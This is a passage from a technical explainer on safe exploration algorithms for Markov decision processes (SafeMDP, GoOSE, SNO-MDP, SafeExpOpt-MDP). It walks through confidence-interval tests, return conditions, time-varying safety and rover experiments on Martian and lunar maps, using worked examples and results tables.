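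Wachi and colleagues say they do not focus on hazards such as rocks and cliffs, where a place is either passable or not. A coarse grid with a cliff in it still has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but L would be so large that the agent could certify hardly any states as safe.

### One expansion per measurement or as many as possible

An algorithm may be able to use a newly certified state to certify its neighbours without further measurement, because a Gaussian process gives a lower bound for every state, including those the agent has not visited. SafeMDP and SNO-MDP still expand the region only once per update, while GoOSE repeats the expansion until it adds no new states.

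Suppose the same measurements give cells 0 to 4 the lower bounds 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, again with h = 0 and L = 0.5. Cell 0 can certify cell 1 but not cell 2, because 0.80 − 1.00 is negative. Cells 1, 2 and 3 can each certify the next cell, though cell 3 does so by only 0.05. SafeMDP needs four updates to reach cell 4, and GoOSE needs one. Neither certifies cell 5, because 0.30 − 0.50 is negative.

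Turchetta and colleagues point out that, in general, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations for a chain of m states, while GoOSE needs one. In each extra iteration, the agent takes a measurement, usually after driving to the measurement site. GoOSE's extra expansions add no risk, because the induction proof holds from one expansion to the next just as it does from one measurement to the next. According to the GoOSE paper, both methods eventually reach the same pessimistic region, so the gain is in speed. The only apparent reason to stop after one expansion is a slightly simpler program.

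The difference matters more for the optimistic region. GoOSE starts with the whole map and, after each measurement, rebuilds the optimistic region outward from the certified states, expanding as many times as the upper bounds allow. Suppose the model's upper bound at cell 1 is 1.7 before the agent has measured there. Cell 3 then passes the optimistic test through cell 1, because 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, and GoOSE includes it immediately. The optimistic region can therefore include a distant goal from the beginning.

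Each update in SNO-MDP extends the previous optimistic region by at most one move. In Murali and colleagues' version, which uses the same formulas, both regions start as the safe seed. After five updates, the optimistic region can reach at most five moves from the seed, and nearly all of the map is outside it. The claim that states outside the region are probably unsafe is least accurate at this stage.

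If later measurements rule out the only passage to a distant group of states, GoOSE drops those states when it next rebuilds the optimistic region. SNO-MDP can keep them because it grows the region from its earlier version and automatically counts any state that was already in it as reachable and returnable. The leftover states don't endanger the agent, and a plan that stays inside the optimistic region cannot reach them.

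The agent has to update the bounds before any of these expansions. With a Gaussian process, the update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with running totals for each square, so a new measurement changes only the squares within a fixed distance. A square with no measurement within that distance has an infinitely wide interval. Its own lower bound cannot show that it is safe, so the Lipschitz test has to certify it from a neighbour.

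On a Martian map of 40 × 40 squares, the exploration phase took their algorithm 0.79 seconds of computing time, against 10.73 for SNO-MDP. They also report certifying 1,979 states, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674. But the map has only 1,600 squares, and they say a sixth of those are unsafe, so something in that comparison must be wrong. It is therefore weak evidence that the faster-to-compute bounds produce a larger region, though the same doubt does not apply to the time saved.

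### The tolerance ε

With noisy measurements, the agent can never narrow an interval to a single point, so some states would stay in the optimistic region almost indefinitely. Suppose that L · d(s, s′) is 1 and that many measurements have narrowed the interval at s′ to [0.95, 1.02]. The pessimistic test gives −0.05 and the optimistic test gives 0.02, so the agent can neither certify s as safe using s′ nor rule it out. If the true value at s′ is exactly 1, more measurements may never resolve this.

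GoOSE avoids this by subtracting a tolerance ε in the optimistic test:

u_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h.

With ε = 0.1, the result in the example is −0.08, and the agent stops trying to certify s through s′. It also stops measuring any state once its interval is no wider than ε. The pessimistic test does not use ε, so the choice of ε does not affect safety.

The tolerance guarantees that exploration ends. Once the interval at s′ is no wider than ε, l_t(s′) is at least u_t(s′) − ε, so any state that passes the optimistic test through s′ also passes the pessimistic test. When this is true throughout the pessimistic region, the optimistic region lies inside the pessimistic one. This is the reverse of what the names suggest, but it only means that the agent has nothing left to learn at this level of accuracy.

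By then, the agent has certified at least everything that an agent could certify if it knew g to within ε, and at most everything that an agent could certify if it knew g exactly. Turchetta and colleagues prove that these limits hold for GoOSE with probability at least 1 − δ, and the earlier SafeMDP paper gives the same limits.

A smaller ε brings the limits closer together but takes more measurements. The guaranteed width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements at that state, so halving ε takes about four times as many. In the SafeMDP experiment on Mars, Turchetta and colleagues set ε to twice the noise level, or 0.15 metres of height. The rover was allowed to climb at most about 0.47 metres in a one-metre step, so ε was nearly a third of the allowed climb.

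A tolerance of that size can matter a great deal if the map has a bottleneck. Suppose a large safe plain lies behind a narrow pass, and exact knowledge of g would certify the pass with a margin of 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever certify the pass, so it guarantees nothing about the plain behind it.

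## The guarantee of a way back

A state can satisfy the safety limit and still be a trap, like the crater on SafeMDP's Martian map. The pessimistic test cannot detect this, because g(s) describes only s itself. The pessimistic region therefore needs separate conditions for reaching a state and for leaving it.

### Reaching and returning

Turchetta and colleagues added two operators for this purpose in SafeMDP. They assume that the agent knows the transition function f, so it can work out the next state f(s, a) for every state s and action a, and that the outcome is never random. For any set of states X, the reach operator adds every state that the agent can enter from X in one step:

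R_reach(X) = X ∪ {f(s, a) : s ∈ X and a is an action available in s}

The return operator works in the other direction. It starts from a target set X and adds states from which one action leads into X. The added states must come from a second set, Y, which contains the states that the agent may pass through:

R_ret(Y, X) = X ∪ {s ∈ Y : f(s, a) ∈ X for some action a}

A way back can take more than one step, so SafeMDP applies the return operator repeatedly, each time to its previous result, until the set stops growing. The limit, R̄_ret(Y, X), contains X and every state in Y that can reach X by a path of any length inside Y.

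Let S_t^− be the pessimistic constraint set after t measurements and X_t^− the pessimistic region, with X_0^− = S_0. The full definition of the region is

X_t^− = S_t^− ∩ R_reach(X_{t−1}^−) ∩ R̄_ret(S_t^−, X_{t−1}^−).

A state must therefore be certified, reachable in one step, and returnable in any number of steps. A longer path in can be built over several updates, because the agent can wait inside the region until the next state is added, but the path back must be complete before the agent takes the first step.

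The optimistic region X_t^+ uses the same operators with the optimistic constraint set S_t^+:

X_t^+ = S_t^+ ∩ R_reach(X_{t−1}^+) ∩ R̄_ret(S_t^+, X_{t−1}^+)

Murali and colleagues use this form. The way back may run through states that the agent has not certified, so it is only a possible way back. The condition still keeps the agent from wasting measurements on places that it could not leave even if the upper bounds proved true.

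### Searching backwards from the old region

A program can find the returnable states by marking the old region and searching backwards from it. In each round, it marks every certified state with an action leading to a marked state, and it stops when a round adds nothing. Every round before the last marks at least one new state, so the search ends within as many rounds as there are states.

The search takes little computation. SafeMDP's Martian map has 120 × 70 squares and four directions of travel, so there are at most 33,600 moves to check. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has to solve a large linear program at every time step, which Turchetta and colleagues call computationally demanding even for small maps. They say their own method needs less computation because it treats which states are safe and which moves exist as separate questions.

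Suppose a map has six cells and the agent starts in A. It can move from A to B or D, from B to C, from C to A or E, from E to C or F, and from F to E. It can also stay where it is. The move from A to B goes down a drop, so the agent can return to A only through C. D is a pit with no way out. Every cell except E passes the pessimistic test.

| Cell | Certified | Reachable from A in one step | Returnable to A | Membership of the region |
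|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seed |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes, through C | Joins at the first update |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Joins at the second update |
| D (pit) | Yes | Yes | No | Never joins |
| E | No | No | No | Needs a certificate |
| F (isolated) | Yes | No | No | Has to wait for E |

The backward search marks A at the start, C in the first round and B in the second. The third round adds nothing, because D has no exit and F's only exit leads into the uncertified E. If the agent later certifies E from C, E joins the region, and F joins at the next update.

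If E passes the optimistic test, the optimistic region eventually contains every cell except D. The agent then has a reason to take measurements in C, where it may learn that E is safe. It has no reason to learn more about the pit, since no value of g would let the agent leave it.

GoOSE repeats both the reach and return operators, so B and C join the region together. However, the formula in the GoOSE paper allows the path into a state to pass through uncertified states. If F also had a drop straight down to A, F would be returnable and the formula would include it, even though the only path in crosses E. An agent restricted to certified paths would find no way to reach F. Shinde and colleagues avoid this by requiring every step of the path in to stay among states already certified and returnable.

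### Why the region stays connected

Lemma 2 of the SafeMDP paper guarantees that the agent can get from any state in X_t^− to any other along a path that stays inside S_t^−. The seed S_0 must also contain a path between any two of its states.

The proof builds the path in three parts. Suppose the agent wants to go from s to s′:

1. Since s is returnable, it has a certified path to some state in X_{t−1}^−. That state has a certified path to X_{t−2}^−, and so on down to the seed.
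2. The agent crosses the seed, if necessary, to the seed state from which the way out to s′ begins.
3. Since s′ is reachable, the agent can enter it in one step from a state in X_{t−1}^−, which it can enter in one step from X_{t−2}^−, and so on. Following these steps forwards from the seed leads to s′.

The first part uses certificates from earlier updates, so the proof requires that certified states stay certified. SafeMDP's intersected intervals ensure this because their lower bounds never fall. But the SafeMDP experiments used the current intervals Q_t(s) directly to determine the certified set. A certified state could then drop out of the set and remove a way back, so the lemma does not strictly apply to those runs.

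The condition on the seed also matters because, if the seed were two separate valleys, the agent could drive out of one and find that its only way back led into the other. It would be safe there but might never get back to where it started.

The path back runs through certified states, which need not be in the region. After the first update in the example, the region is {A, B} and the way back from B goes through C, so a route planner that searched only the region would not find it. The main text of the SafeMDP paper restricts the planner to the region, but the pseudocode has it search the certified set, and the lemma supports the pseudocode.

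If the agent can reverse every move, it can leave any state the way it came, so every certified, reachable state is also returnable. This is true of the grids on which Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm, where a cell is equally safe from every direction, and of the GoOSE experiments, where the limit on steepness is the same uphill and downhill. The return condition therefore excluded no states in either set of experiments. Their good results are not evidence that the condition works, although SafeMDP's crater experiment does test it.

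### What the guarantee covers

During a trip, the agent may be in a certified state outside the region, such as C on the way from B to A. It can still finish the trip, since later measurements never remove a certificate, and from its destination it can reach any other state in the region. It therefore always has a certified way back to the seed. Returning adds nothing to the failure probability, since δ already covers every certified state.

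The guarantee doesn't limit how long the return takes. On an open grid of 40 × 40 squares, the longest trip between two squares is 78 moves, but on a map that forces the rover to zigzag between obstacles, it could be about 800. SafeMDP always picks the most uncertain expander, wherever it is, so the rover may have to cross the region for every measurement. Murali and colleagues prove that exploration takes at most the length of the longest trip times the number of states times the number of measurements needed per state. With 78 moves, 1,600 states and 10 measurements per state, that is about 1.25 million moves. They expect far fewer in practice, because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty at neighbouring states.

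The guarantee also fails if a disturbance pushes the agent off its route. Shinde and colleagues criticise SafeMDP and GoOSE for neglecting random transitions, such as a rover skidding. In the six-cell map, a rover that skidded from A into the pit would be stuck, even though its plan never included D.

δ also does not cover a mistake in the transition function. If the move from C to A were blocked, a rover in B would have no way home, however accurate its intervals were. A mistake in the intervals does count towards δ, but it can do more damage than a single violation. If the agent wrongly certifies the only passage to a large area, everything behind that passage appears returnable.

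### Safety that depends on the direction of travel

In the six-cell example, the agent knows in advance that the pit has no exit, but a rover on unfamiliar terrain has to learn whether it can climb back out. A safety function that assigns one number to each place cannot represent the difference between driving down a slope and driving up it.

Turchetta and colleagues solve this by adding an action-state s_a for every state s and action a. When the agent takes action a in s, it first enters s_a, which leads only to f(s, a). The safety function assigns a value to s_a, so moving from one square to the next can have a different value from moving back. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, but the model gets larger because each square on the Martian map needs up to four extra states.

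For the rover, the value of a move from s to s′ is the drop in height, H(s) − H(s′), where H is the altitude. The squares are one metre apart and the threshold is h = −0.47 metres, which corresponds to a 25-degree climb. If the ground inside a crater is 0.6 metres lower than the rim one square away, driving in is safe because its value is 0.6, but driving out is unsafe because its value is −0.6, which is below the threshold. The backward search can't use the move out, so the crater stays out of the region unless the rover finds another exit.

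The rover measures heights, and SafeMDP models H from these measurements with a Gaussian process. Each move's value is the difference between two heights, so the model also gives a best guess and a standard deviation for every move. The prior standard deviation is 10 metres for a single height but only about 0.9 metres for the difference between neighbouring squares, because their heights are strongly correlated under the kernel.

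With SafeMDP's settings, measuring two neighbouring squares reduces the standard deviation for the next move along the same line to about 0.24 metres. The interval extends 1.41 standard deviations each way, or about 0.34 metres. On level ground the best guess is zero, so the lower bound is −0.34 metres in both directions, and the rover may drive on.

Suppose instead that the ground falls by 0.3 metres per metre. The downhill move easily passes. The uphill move has a best guess of about −0.3 and a lower bound of about −0.6, so it fails, and the rover stays where it is unless another way back passes. The rover could climb this slope, which is only 17 degrees, but the height estimates are still too uncertain to show that. More height measurements could make them precise enough.

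GoOSE also uses action-states but treats both directions alike, so a slope too steep to climb is also forbidden on the way down. The rover can therefore always return the way it came, but it cannot use a loop like A, B, C, where it goes down a steep slope and comes back up a gentle one.

### When the way back can expire

All of this assumes that the safety function g does not change over time. Near the Moon's poles, sunlight shifts over hours and days, so a solar-powered rover's route may be lit on the way in and dark on the way out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) extends SafeMDP to a function g(t, s) that depends on time as well as place.

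They use a spatio-temporal Gaussian process, whose kernel measures how close two measurements are in both space and time, so an old measurement is less informative about present conditions than a recent one. They also assume that g changes by at most L_s per unit of distance and L_t per time step.

Certificates now expire without new measurements. Suppose h = 0, L_s = 0.5 per cell, L_t = 0.1 per step, and the lower bound in cell 0 is 0.8. Cell 0 then stays certified for eight more steps. The lower bound in the next cell starts at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so that cell stays certified for only three.

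SafeMDP requires a way back to the previous region, which is sufficient if that region remains safe. When safety changes, the agent needs somewhere that will be safe when it makes its next move, so the target should be the next region, X_{t+1}^−. But that region depends on the current one, which would make the definition circular. Wachi and colleagues replace it with a conservative set G that the agent can compute from what it already knows:

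G = {s : l_t(t − 1, s′) − L_s · d(s, s′) − 2L_t ≥ h for some s′ ∈ X_{t−1}^−}

The term 2L_t allows for the two steps between t − 1 and t + 1. The region becomes

X_t^− = S_t^− ∩ R_reach(X_{t−1}^−) ∩ R_ret(S_t^−, G),

where the test for S_t^− subtracts L_t once.

The return operator is written without its bar because the algorithm applies it only once. It therefore guarantees a safe place for the next step but not a way back. A rover could follow a shrinking patch of sunlight into a corner, with one safe move available each time until there were none. The paper's theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that a state the agent enters is safe, provided the agent has a certified state to choose, but no counterpart of Lemma 2 ensures that it will have one.

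The algorithm tries to choose moves that make such dead ends less likely. It considers only the next step, because conditions may change during a longer trip. Among the certified options, preferably expanders, it picks the one where the best guess for g plus three times the width of the interval is highest. The width favours places where the agent can learn a lot, and the best guess favours places that should stay safe for longer.

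Wachi and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids of 20 × 20 cells and on one simulated lunar landscape. They compared it with a version that ignored time and another that modelled space and time separately, without the part of the kernel that combines them. In the table, precision is the share of cells classified as safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe cells that the algorithm found.

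| Method | Failures, random grids | Precision | Recall | Unsafe actions, lunar test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Space and time separate | 25 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Time ignored | 36 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

The full method was safer and found at least as many safe cells. This is strong evidence that modelling time helps, but much weaker evidence that the new return condition does, because no version in the comparison left out only that condition. The results also don't show how often the agent ran out of certified moves.

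The lunar test was easier than the real Moon would be. It covered one square kilometre near the south pole over about 15 days, with image brightness as the safety function. Few images of the area were available, so Wachi and colleagues took five and filled in the 200 time steps by linear interpolation. Each spot therefore brightened or darkened steadily for about 50 steps at a time, whereas a real shadow can cross a spot quickly. Even so, if they measured time in steps, their setting of L_t = 0.01 allows a change of only 0.5 over 50 steps, a quarter of the brightness range, so a spot that went from full sun to deep shadow between two images would have broken the assumption. They also exclude hazards that appear within a single step.

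The later paper *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) handles the ageing of intervals more explicitly. Its algorithm widens each old interval by the largest possible change in g before intersecting it with the new one. If g can change by 0.1 per step, [0.3, 0.5] first becomes [0.2, 0.6]. The certified set can then shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. The algorithm chooses settings for equipment such as gas compressors, so it has no return paths to maintain. Stopping would not help a rover whose position was about to become unsafe.

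A rover in that situation needs to plan its entire return in space and time. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) does this for a solar-powered rover that must get out of the dark near the lunar south pole. For each starting state, it computes the actions that give the rover the best chance of reaching a safe place with enough battery charge left, given how the sunlight moves. Even with these actions, escape may be far from certain if the rover starts deep in the shadow or develops a fault on the way.

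## Enlarging the pessimistic region: the whole boundary or only what a goal needs

The threshold test and the return condition determine where the agent may go, but not where it should measure next. Any choice inside the pessimistic region is equally safe, because the same δ covers every certified state, but the choice affects how many measurements the agent needs, how far it travels and how much reward it finds along the way. SafeMDP tries to certify every state it can reach. Two later algorithms, SafeExpOpt-MDP and GoOSE, focus on the states that could help them collect a reward or reach a goal.

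### One round of SafeMDP

SafeMDP starts from the safe seed and repeats the same round for every measurement:

1. It updates the confidence intervals, which gives new bounds l_t(s) and u_t(s).
2. It recomputes the pessimistic region with the threshold, reach and return conditions.
3. It lists the expanders, the states in the region whose measurement could certify a new state.
4. It picks the expander with the widest interval, u_t(s) − l_t(s).
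5. The agent travels there by the shortest certified path, which the program finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes through a network.
6. The agent takes one noisy measurement.
7. The run ends if there are no expanders, or if none has an interval wider than ε.

Formally, a state s in the pessimistic region is an expander if some uncertified state s′ satisfies

u_t(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

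Turchetta and colleagues choose the widest interval because one noisy measurement is most informative where the agent knows least.

In the earlier example with four cells in a line, h = 0, L = 0.5 and the region after the first update is {0, 1}. The interval is [0.8, 1.4] at cell 0 and, say, [0.2, 1.7] at cell 1. Both cells are expanders because cell 2 is still uncertified and both 1.4 − 1.0 and 1.7 − 0.5 are positive. Cell 1 has the wider interval, so the agent goes there to measure. If the measurement narrows the interval to [0.3, 0.4], cell 1 stops being an expander, since 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. Cell 0 is still an expander, so the agent drives back to measure there.

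The definition ignores whether the agent could enter s′ or leave it again. An uncertified pit next to the region therefore makes its neighbours expanders, and the agent may take measurements to certify a place that the return condition will exclude anyway. Murali and colleagues avoid this by defining an expander as a state from which one action leads to a state in the optimistic region but outside the pessimistic one. The optimistic region never includes pits, so the agent takes no measurements to certify them.

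SafeMDP's stopping rule also has a flaw. It can end a run too early if a programmer follows the pseudocode literally. In another earlier example, the lower bounds at cells 0 to 4 were 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, and SafeMDP needed four updates to certify them all. Suppose the intervals at these cells are already narrower than ε. After the first update the region is {0, 1}, and the run ends because the remaining expanders are accurate enough. Three more updates would have certified cells 2 to 4 without any new measurement. A program should let the region finish growing before it applies the stopping rule.

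### What the coverage theorem says

SafeMDP's main theorem covers both safety and completeness. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits satisfies g(s) ≥ h, and after at most t* measurements the pessimistic region satisfies

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ X_t^− ⊆ R̄_0(S_0).

Of the two limits described earlier, R̄_ε(S_0) contains the states that an agent could certify, reach and leave safely if it knew g to within ε. R̄_0(S_0) is the same set for an agent that knows g exactly, so it is the true safely reachable region.

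The number t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_{t*} Γ_{t*}) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S_0)| / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ),

where the vertical bars mean the number of states in the set. The formula assumes that the prior variance of g is at most 1.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Size of R̄_0(S_0) | Number of states the agent could safely reach | Twice the states, about twice the measurements |
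| ε | Accuracy at which the agent stops | Half the tolerance, about four times the measurements |
| β_t | Square of the width factor, in SafeMDP's convention | Wider intervals take longer to narrow |
| Γ_t | Maximum information gain from t measurements | A rougher g takes more measurements |
| C | Effect of the noise variance λ | 1.7 for a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 11.5 for 1 |

The proof divides the run into periods during which the region does not grow. If a period lasts long enough, every expander's interval becomes narrower than ε. The region must then grow, unless it already contains all of R̄_ε(S_0). It can grow at most once for each state in R̄_0(S_0), so the length of the whole run is at most the maximum length of a period times the number of those states.

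This bound is very loose. In an invented example with 1,000 states, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.2, β = 2 and Γ = 20, it allows up to 1,733 measurements per period and 1.7 million for the whole run. But two measurements at a state are enough to narrow its interval to 0.2 with these settings, so measuring every state twice would take only 2,000. The bound is so much larger because the proof allows a full period for each state added. The proof also ignores all measurements from before the period began, as Turchetta and colleagues later pointed out in the GoOSE paper. Using the β_t that the theorem prescribes, which was over a million in the earlier comparison of formulas, would raise the bound to more than a trillion.

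The theorem is still useful because it shows that SafeMDP finishes and learns everything it could at accuracy ε. But it is of very little use for estimating how long a real mission would take, especially since it bounds the number of measurements and not the moves between them.

### Five strategies on one Martian map

Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with four other strategies, including the two partial versions described earlier, on the Martian map with the crater. The rover starts on fairly flat ground near the top of the 120 by 70 metre area. There is a hill it cannot climb in the top right corner, and the crater is in the bottom right. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

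| Strategy | What it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nothing | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| Most uncertain safe move | Expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No way back | Return condition | Soon got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | Safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
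| Random moves | All of these | Attempted an unsafe move after exploring for a while |

A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why the agent needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. It needs one because it can get stuck even in safe states, as the rover in the third row did without ever breaking the slope limit.

The second row is the best evidence for expanders. Both strategies follow the same safety rules and measure where uncertainty is highest, but only SafeMDP limits its measurements to those that could enlarge the region. SafeMDP still left some safe squares near the crater uncertified because the model had too little data there.

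The experiment compares SafeMDP only with partial versions of itself and simple baselines. Two reviewers complained that it left out Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although it copied their setting. Turchetta and colleagues also say that they had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage on such a coarse grid. A reviewer also asked how anyone could do this tuning before knowing the terrain, and how much safety depended on getting it right. The experiment varies neither the map nor the settings, so it cannot answer these questions.

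### The objection to learning the whole boundary

SafeMDP is designed only to enlarge its region. If the rover is supposed to reach a rock to the north and the widest confidence interval is at the southern edge, it drives south. A reviewer of the paper worried that the robot could oscillate between two distant ends of the map, and nothing in the algorithm prevents this. Another asked whether exploration had to finish before the agent could start optimising its reward.

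Turchetta and colleagues made the same criticism themselves three years later. They illustrated it with StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt that first enlarges the certified set and then looks for the best option inside it. In their example, StageOpt keeps testing options close to the safety limit even though the best option is already known to be safe. Those tests locate the limit more precisely but cannot improve the final choice.

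Testing the whole boundary tends to waste more effort as the number of dimensions grows. A certified interval on a line has only two ends to test, while a certified square on a grid has 36 edge cells if it measures 10 × 10 and 396 if it measures 100 × 100. An agent heading for a single goal may need to learn about only a few of those cells.

### SafeExpOpt-MDP: planning in two versions of the world

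Wachi and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with SafeExpOpt-MDP, the algorithm described earlier that sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain. It makes an optimistic and a pessimistic plan. Each plan gives a value J(s) for every state, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there:

J(s) = max over actions a of I(s′) · [r̂(s′) + bonus + γ J(s′)], where s′ = f(s, a).

Here r̂(s′) is the estimated reward at the next state, and the bonus encourages the agent to visit states where that estimate is imprecise. The indicator I(s′) is 1 if the plan may use s′ and 0 if not. The optimistic plan may use both safe and uncertain states, while the pessimistic plan may use only safe ones. The plans are otherwise identical, so any difference between their values comes from the uncertain states.

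If Ĵ is the optimistic value and J̄ the pessimistic one, the agent moves to the safe next state with the highest score

J̄(s′) + η [Ĵ(s′) − J̄(s′)].

The difference in brackets is the most the agent could gain if all the uncertain states turned out to be safe. An uncertain area with nothing valuable in or behind it changes neither plan, so the agent has no reason to investigate it, although SafeMDP would.

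Suppose one neighbouring square leads towards a valuable rock behind a pass that may be unsafe. That square is worth 10 if the pass is safe and 2 if not. Another square is worth 5 either way. With η = 0.5, the first square scores 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the agent goes there to learn about the pass. With η = 0.2, the first square scores 3.6, so the agent chooses the second square.

Wachi and colleagues compared the algorithm with SafeMDP and with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, first on 100 random grids of 30 × 30 squares and then on two maps of Mars. They ran 100 iterations on each random grid, with η = 0.5. In the Mars tests, the rover earned a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and nothing elsewhere. The first map covered 40 by 30 metres with one-metre squares, and the second covered 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater with 25-metre squares.

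| Method | Normalised reward, random grids | Explored, random grids | Reward, first Mars map | Reward, second Mars map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 7.4% | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 | 8.6% | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 10.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | – | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.00 | – | 63 | 458 |

On the random grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP collected about 10% more reward than SafeMDP while exploring less of the map. Rewards varied a lot between grids, with spreads of 0.183 and 0.248 around the two averages. If these are standard deviations, the lead of 0.073 over SafeMDP is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The lead of 0.034 over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

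In the row with safety known in advance, the agent knew every safe square but had to discover the reward, and it got 0.841. Not knowing g therefore lowered SafeMDP's result by 0.140 and SafeExpOpt-MDP's by 0.067, about half as much. The rest of the shortfall comes from not knowing where the reward is, and better safe exploration could not remove it.

This matters even more on the second Mars map, where an agent that knew both the safety and reward functions collected a reward of 458 and one that knew only the safety function collected 78. The ground around the starting point was safe and had no reward, so every direction looked the same and the rover moved at random until it found the region of interest. SafeMDP scored 0 there, which shows how badly pure exploration can do when the reward is concentrated in one place. The score is not a fair measure of SafeMDP, which was not designed to look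 for reward.

### What SafeExpOpt-MDP does not guarantee

SafeExpOpt-MDP inherits SafeMDP's protection against unsafe states, because it chooses its next state from the same kind of region. It has no counterpart to the coverage theorem. Its own theorem concerns the score. With high probability, on all but a limited number of steps, the score the agent computes lies within a small error of

η V̂* + (1 − η) V̄*,

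the weighted average of the best possible values in the optimistic and pessimistic worlds. This is a statement about the planning calculation. The true value of the best safe policy lies somewhere between V̄* and V̂*, but the theorem does not say where, and it does not say that the gap between them ever closes.

The gap may stay open, because a careful agent rarely gets enough evidence to classify an uncertain state as unsafe. Suppose the valuable rock lies behind a pass that is slightly too steep to certify. The optimistic plan still leads to the rock, and because there is no tolerance ε at which the agent gives up, it may stay near the pass indefinitely when it could be collecting smaller rewards elsewhere.

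With a small η, the agent may instead prefer a modest certain reward forever and never take the measurements that would let it reach a much larger one. In the GoOSE paper, Turchetta and colleagues point out that SafeExpOpt-MDP cannot guarantee finding a path to a given goal even if one exists. Wachi and colleagues leave proving their method's convergence rate to future work.

### GoOSE: checking another algorithm's suggestions

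Many good algorithms exist for finding high rewards or optimising unknown functions, but most of them ignore safety. GoOSE lets such an algorithm suggest where to go and checks that each suggestion is safe before the agent acts on it.

The outer loop works as follows:

1. The unsafe algorithm suggests a state x* from the optimistic region.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic region, the agent goes there, observes the reward and reports it to the unsafe algorithm, which makes its next suggestion.
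3. If not, GoOSE takes a safety measurement somewhere in the pessimistic region and recomputes both regions.
4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until x* either joins the pessimistic region or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the unsafe algorithm has to suggest something else.

The goal-directed part is the choice of measurement in step 3. GoOSE gives every state that is in the optimistic region but not yet certified a priority, which says how useful it would be for reaching x*. It then looks for the highest-priority state z that a measurement could certify immediately, meaning that some state s in the pessimistic region satisfies

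u_t(s) − L · d(s, z) ≥ h and u_t(s) − l_t(s) > ε.

The agent measures the most uncertain state that meets both conditions. This is SafeMDP's rule restricted to expanders that help with the current goal. If every state has the same priority, the two rules are the same.

In the row of four cells, suppose the unsafe algorithm suggests cell 3, and the upper bounds are 1.4 at cell 0 and 1.7 at cell 1. Cell 3 has the highest priority. A measurement at cell 1 could certify cell 3, because 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7, but one at cell 0 could not, because 1.4 − 1.5 is negative. The agent therefore measures at cell 1. If the row also continued to the left of cell 0, SafeMDP might measure there first, but GoOSE would not, because certifying cells on the left would not help certify cell 3.

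Turchetta and colleagues recommend basing the priority on the lowest-cost path from z to x* through the optimistic region, so that the agent learns first about states close to the goal. For the path-finding experiments, they add the cost of getting from the start to z through certified states and multiply the remaining cost from z to the goal by a factor above 1. This factor favours finding some path early over finding the best one immediately. The designer can choose any other priority without affecting safety.

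### GoOSE's theorem

Under the same kind of assumptions as SafeMDP's theorem, GoOSE keeps the agent safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, there is a time within the worst-case number of measurements at which

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ X_t^+ ⊆ X_t^− ⊆ R̄_0(S_0).

The tolerance ε brings the optimistic region inside the pessimistic one. From then on, the agent can act immediately on every suggestion from the unsafe algorithm, because that algorithm may choose only from the optimistic region.

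The result holds for any priority because GoOSE never measures a state again once the state's interval is no wider than ε, so each state needs only a limited number of measurements. A poor priority can delay the agent, but the measuring still ends. SafeExpOpt-MDP doesn't have this stopping rule.

As a corollary, if the unsafe algorithm's suggestions depend only on the observations, it behaves as if it had been given a safe set at the start, apart from the extra safety measurements. That set contains everything in R̄_ε(S_0) and nothing outside R̄_0(S_0). Any regret bound proven for the algorithm therefore still holds within the set. If the goal is the shortest path to a fixed place, GoOSE eventually finds the shortest one within the part of the map it can learn about.

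GoOSE's worst case is no better than SafeMDP's. An unsafe algorithm that suggests places all over the map can force GoOSE to learn the entire boundary. A rejected suggestion also gives the unsafe algorithm no information about reward, although GoOSE may have made many measurements to evaluate it. How many measurements GoOSE saves therefore depends on the quality of the suggestions and can only be determined by experiment.

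### How much GoOSE saved

Turchetta and colleagues first combined GoOSE with GP-UCB, which had broken the safety limit in the SafeOpt experiments. They compared this combination with SafeOpt and StageOpt at optimising random functions in one and two dimensions. GoOSE approached the best safe option faster than both, and its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where there is more irrelevant boundary to test.

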